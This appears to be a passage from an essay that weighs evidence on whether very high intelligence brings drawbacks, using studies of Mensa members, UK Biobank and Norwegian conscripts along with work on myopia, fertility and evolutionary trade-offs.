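The psychologist Jensen (1996) argued that exceptional achievement comes from several traits that multiply together. Even if each trait follows a normal curve, their product can be extremely lopsided. If one scientist is 30 per cent better than another at each of eight things, such as choosing problems, persisting with them and writing up results, the first will achieve about eight times as much. The better scientist doesn't have to be close to a limit, or far beyond the normal range, in any of them.

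Lubinski (2016) quotes Terman's conclusion that general ability tests can't predict the direction of a person's achievement, because interests and special aptitudes also play a large part. So someone with an extraordinary mind might spend their life on a subject that nobody remembers.

So the size of a gap in publications or fame doesn't prove the size of the gap in ability. On Jensen's model, somebody twice as good at solving problems as a colleague but half as persistent would achieve about as much. Cannell doubts that von Neumann was ten times better than Einstein, and he could be right about their achievements, but that wouldn't show that brains level off.

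### Mensa members and other clever people

The other prediction is that the most able people are harmed by their ability. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018) seem to have found this in *High intelligence: A risk factor for psychological and physiological overexcitabilities*. They surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, and compared the members' diagnoses with national averages.

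| Condition | Mensa members | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 26.8% | 9.5% |
| Anxiety disorders | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| ADHD | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Autism | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Environmental allergies, such as to pollen | 33.2% | 10.6% |
| Asthma | 15.4% | 7.4% |

Karpinski and colleagues suggest that a highly intelligent brain overreacts to its surroundings, and that the resulting stress disturbs the immune system.

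But most people who qualify for Mensa never join. Suppose that 10 per cent of them have a mood disorder, the same as everyone else, and that those with a disorder are three times as likely to join. Then 25 per cent of members will have one, almost as many as in the survey, even though intelligence has no effect on the risk.

This is plausible, since parents and teachers often have a child tested because of a behavioural problem, and lonely adults may be more interested in joining a society. Only about 20 to 25 per cent of eligible members took part, and people with a condition might have been keener to answer questions about it. Karpinski and colleagues also had no control group that filled in the same survey.

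*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of these problems by using UK Biobank, whose volunteers took cognitive tests as part of a general health study. It compared 16,137 people who scored more than 2 SD above the British average with 236,273 people within 2 SD of it. The high scorers had 31 per cent lower odds of general anxiety and 33 per cent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They were no more likely to have any of the other mental disorders studied, though several were too rare in the sample to compare reliably.

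People with high scores had also experienced less abuse and other trauma, which may explain some of the difference. Eczema and food allergies were more common among high scorers, but asthma and hay fever were less common, which contradicts the Mensa result for asthma.

UK Biobank has its own selection problem, because healthy and educated people are more likely to volunteer. The Norwegian data largely avoid this, since they cover 96 per cent of the eligible men. Nordmo and colleagues found that family doctors had diagnosed a mental disorder between the ages of 36 and 40 in about 30 per cent of the lowest-scoring group and 10 per cent of the highest. The link was weaker when brothers were compared but did not disappear, so family background can't explain all of it. Able men might be less willing to see a doctor, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

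These studies are good evidence that people with an IQ of 135 don't usually have worse mental health because of it, but much weaker evidence about people with an IQ of 160. If the scores of Williams and colleagues' high-IQ group were distributed like the top of a normal curve, about 94 per cent of the group had IQs between 130 and 145, and only about 22 people were above 160. Even if a disorder were five times as common in those 22 people, the overall result would hardly change.

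Karpinski and colleagues cite a study by Camilla Benbow of more than 400 students at about the 1 in 10,000 level of ability. Around half had allergies, asthma or other immune problems, a higher share than expected. These students are closer to the group we want to know about, but the study is old and fairly small, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a large sample and a proper comparison group.

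### Bipolar disorder, autism and short sight

Some possible drawbacks of high ability have stronger support than the general claim about mental health. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, describes two long-term studies in which people with high ability were more likely to develop bipolar disorder, although other mental disorders were less common among them. One of these studies defined high ability as an IQ above 115. In Norway, bipolar disorder was the one condition that had no strong link with test scores in either direction.

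The evidence linking autism to high test scores is mostly genetic, and a genetic correlation doesn't mean that high scorers are autistic more often. Karpinski and colleagues describe a study of 9,863 people in the general population, in which those with more variants linked to autism did slightly better on cognitive tests. Another group of 1,522 people showed the same pattern. Yet many autistic people have an intellectual disability, and diagnosed autism was barely more common in Mensa than elsewhere. UK Biobank data can't settle the question because so few participants reported being autistic. *A cross-disorder PRS-pheWAS of 5 major psychiatric disorders in UK Biobank* gives the number as 143 of 334,976, when a rate of 1 per cent would give about 3,350.

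A genetic correlation doesn't prove that a better brain causes the illness either. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* found that variants for intelligence were associated with many conditions, including anorexia, insomnia, heart disease and diabetes. After allowing for the variants' links with education, only the association with schizophrenia remained. Education might affect health through jobs, income or smoking, so at least some of these genetic links may have little to do with how the brain is built.

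Short sight has the clearest link with high ability. Williams and colleagues found that high scorers had 93 per cent higher odds of being short-sighted. If 30 per cent of average people were short-sighted, about 45 per cent of high scorers would be. Longer education can make people short-sighted, but allowing for it only reduced the difference in odds to 75 per cent. Williams and colleagues think that some of the same genes probably affect both traits. Short sight may therefore be a trade-off for higher intelligence, but it is a minor one because glasses can correct it.

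### Longer lives and smaller families

Physical health in general runs against what the ceiling view predicts. Besides the link with lifespan that Alexander described, Williams and colleagues cite studies in which people whose childhood IQ was 15 points higher had a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of accidents and of heart, lung and digestive disease. Genes may explain part of this, but safer jobs and better medical care probably help too.

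The number of children matters more for evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg pointed out that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. But in Sweden, Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay found in 2019 that men who scored higher on intelligence tests at conscription had more children, mainly because men with low scores were more likely to have none. The link was stronger when they compared brothers.

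Genetic studies can give a different answer. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that Icelanders with more genetic variants linked to more education had fewer children, enough to lower the average polygenic score for education by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. But those variants affect more than intelligence. Someone who spends longer at university may start a family later, whether or not they are unusually intelligent.

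### Modern costs and ancestral ones

The argument from evolution is about disadvantages that our ancestors faced, which may have been quite different from today's. A woman in Reykjavik who delays having children until she has a doctorate relies on contraception and universities, neither of which existed for most of human history. The genes that lead her to have a smaller family today might have had no effect on a hunter-gatherer's family size, or might have helped her feed more children.

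The same is true of short sight. People who rarely do close work are less likely to become short-sighted, so the variants involved might have done our ancestors very little harm, even though short sight could have been dangerous for a hunter. Allergies also depend on modern surroundings, and seem to be more common in cities.

Some past drawbacks of higher intelligence, such as the extra food that a larger brain needs, would not show up in a modern health survey, so the good health of high scorers doesn't show that natural selection never limited intelligence. But it suggests that, at least up to an IQ of about 145, people can now be much more able than average without an obvious drawback.

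To measure the past disadvantages of higher intelligence directly, researchers would need test scores and family sizes from people living as our ancestors did. Ancient DNA can show whether variants linked to intelligence became more or less common, but not whether their carriers were hungrier, died in childbirth more often or had fewer children.
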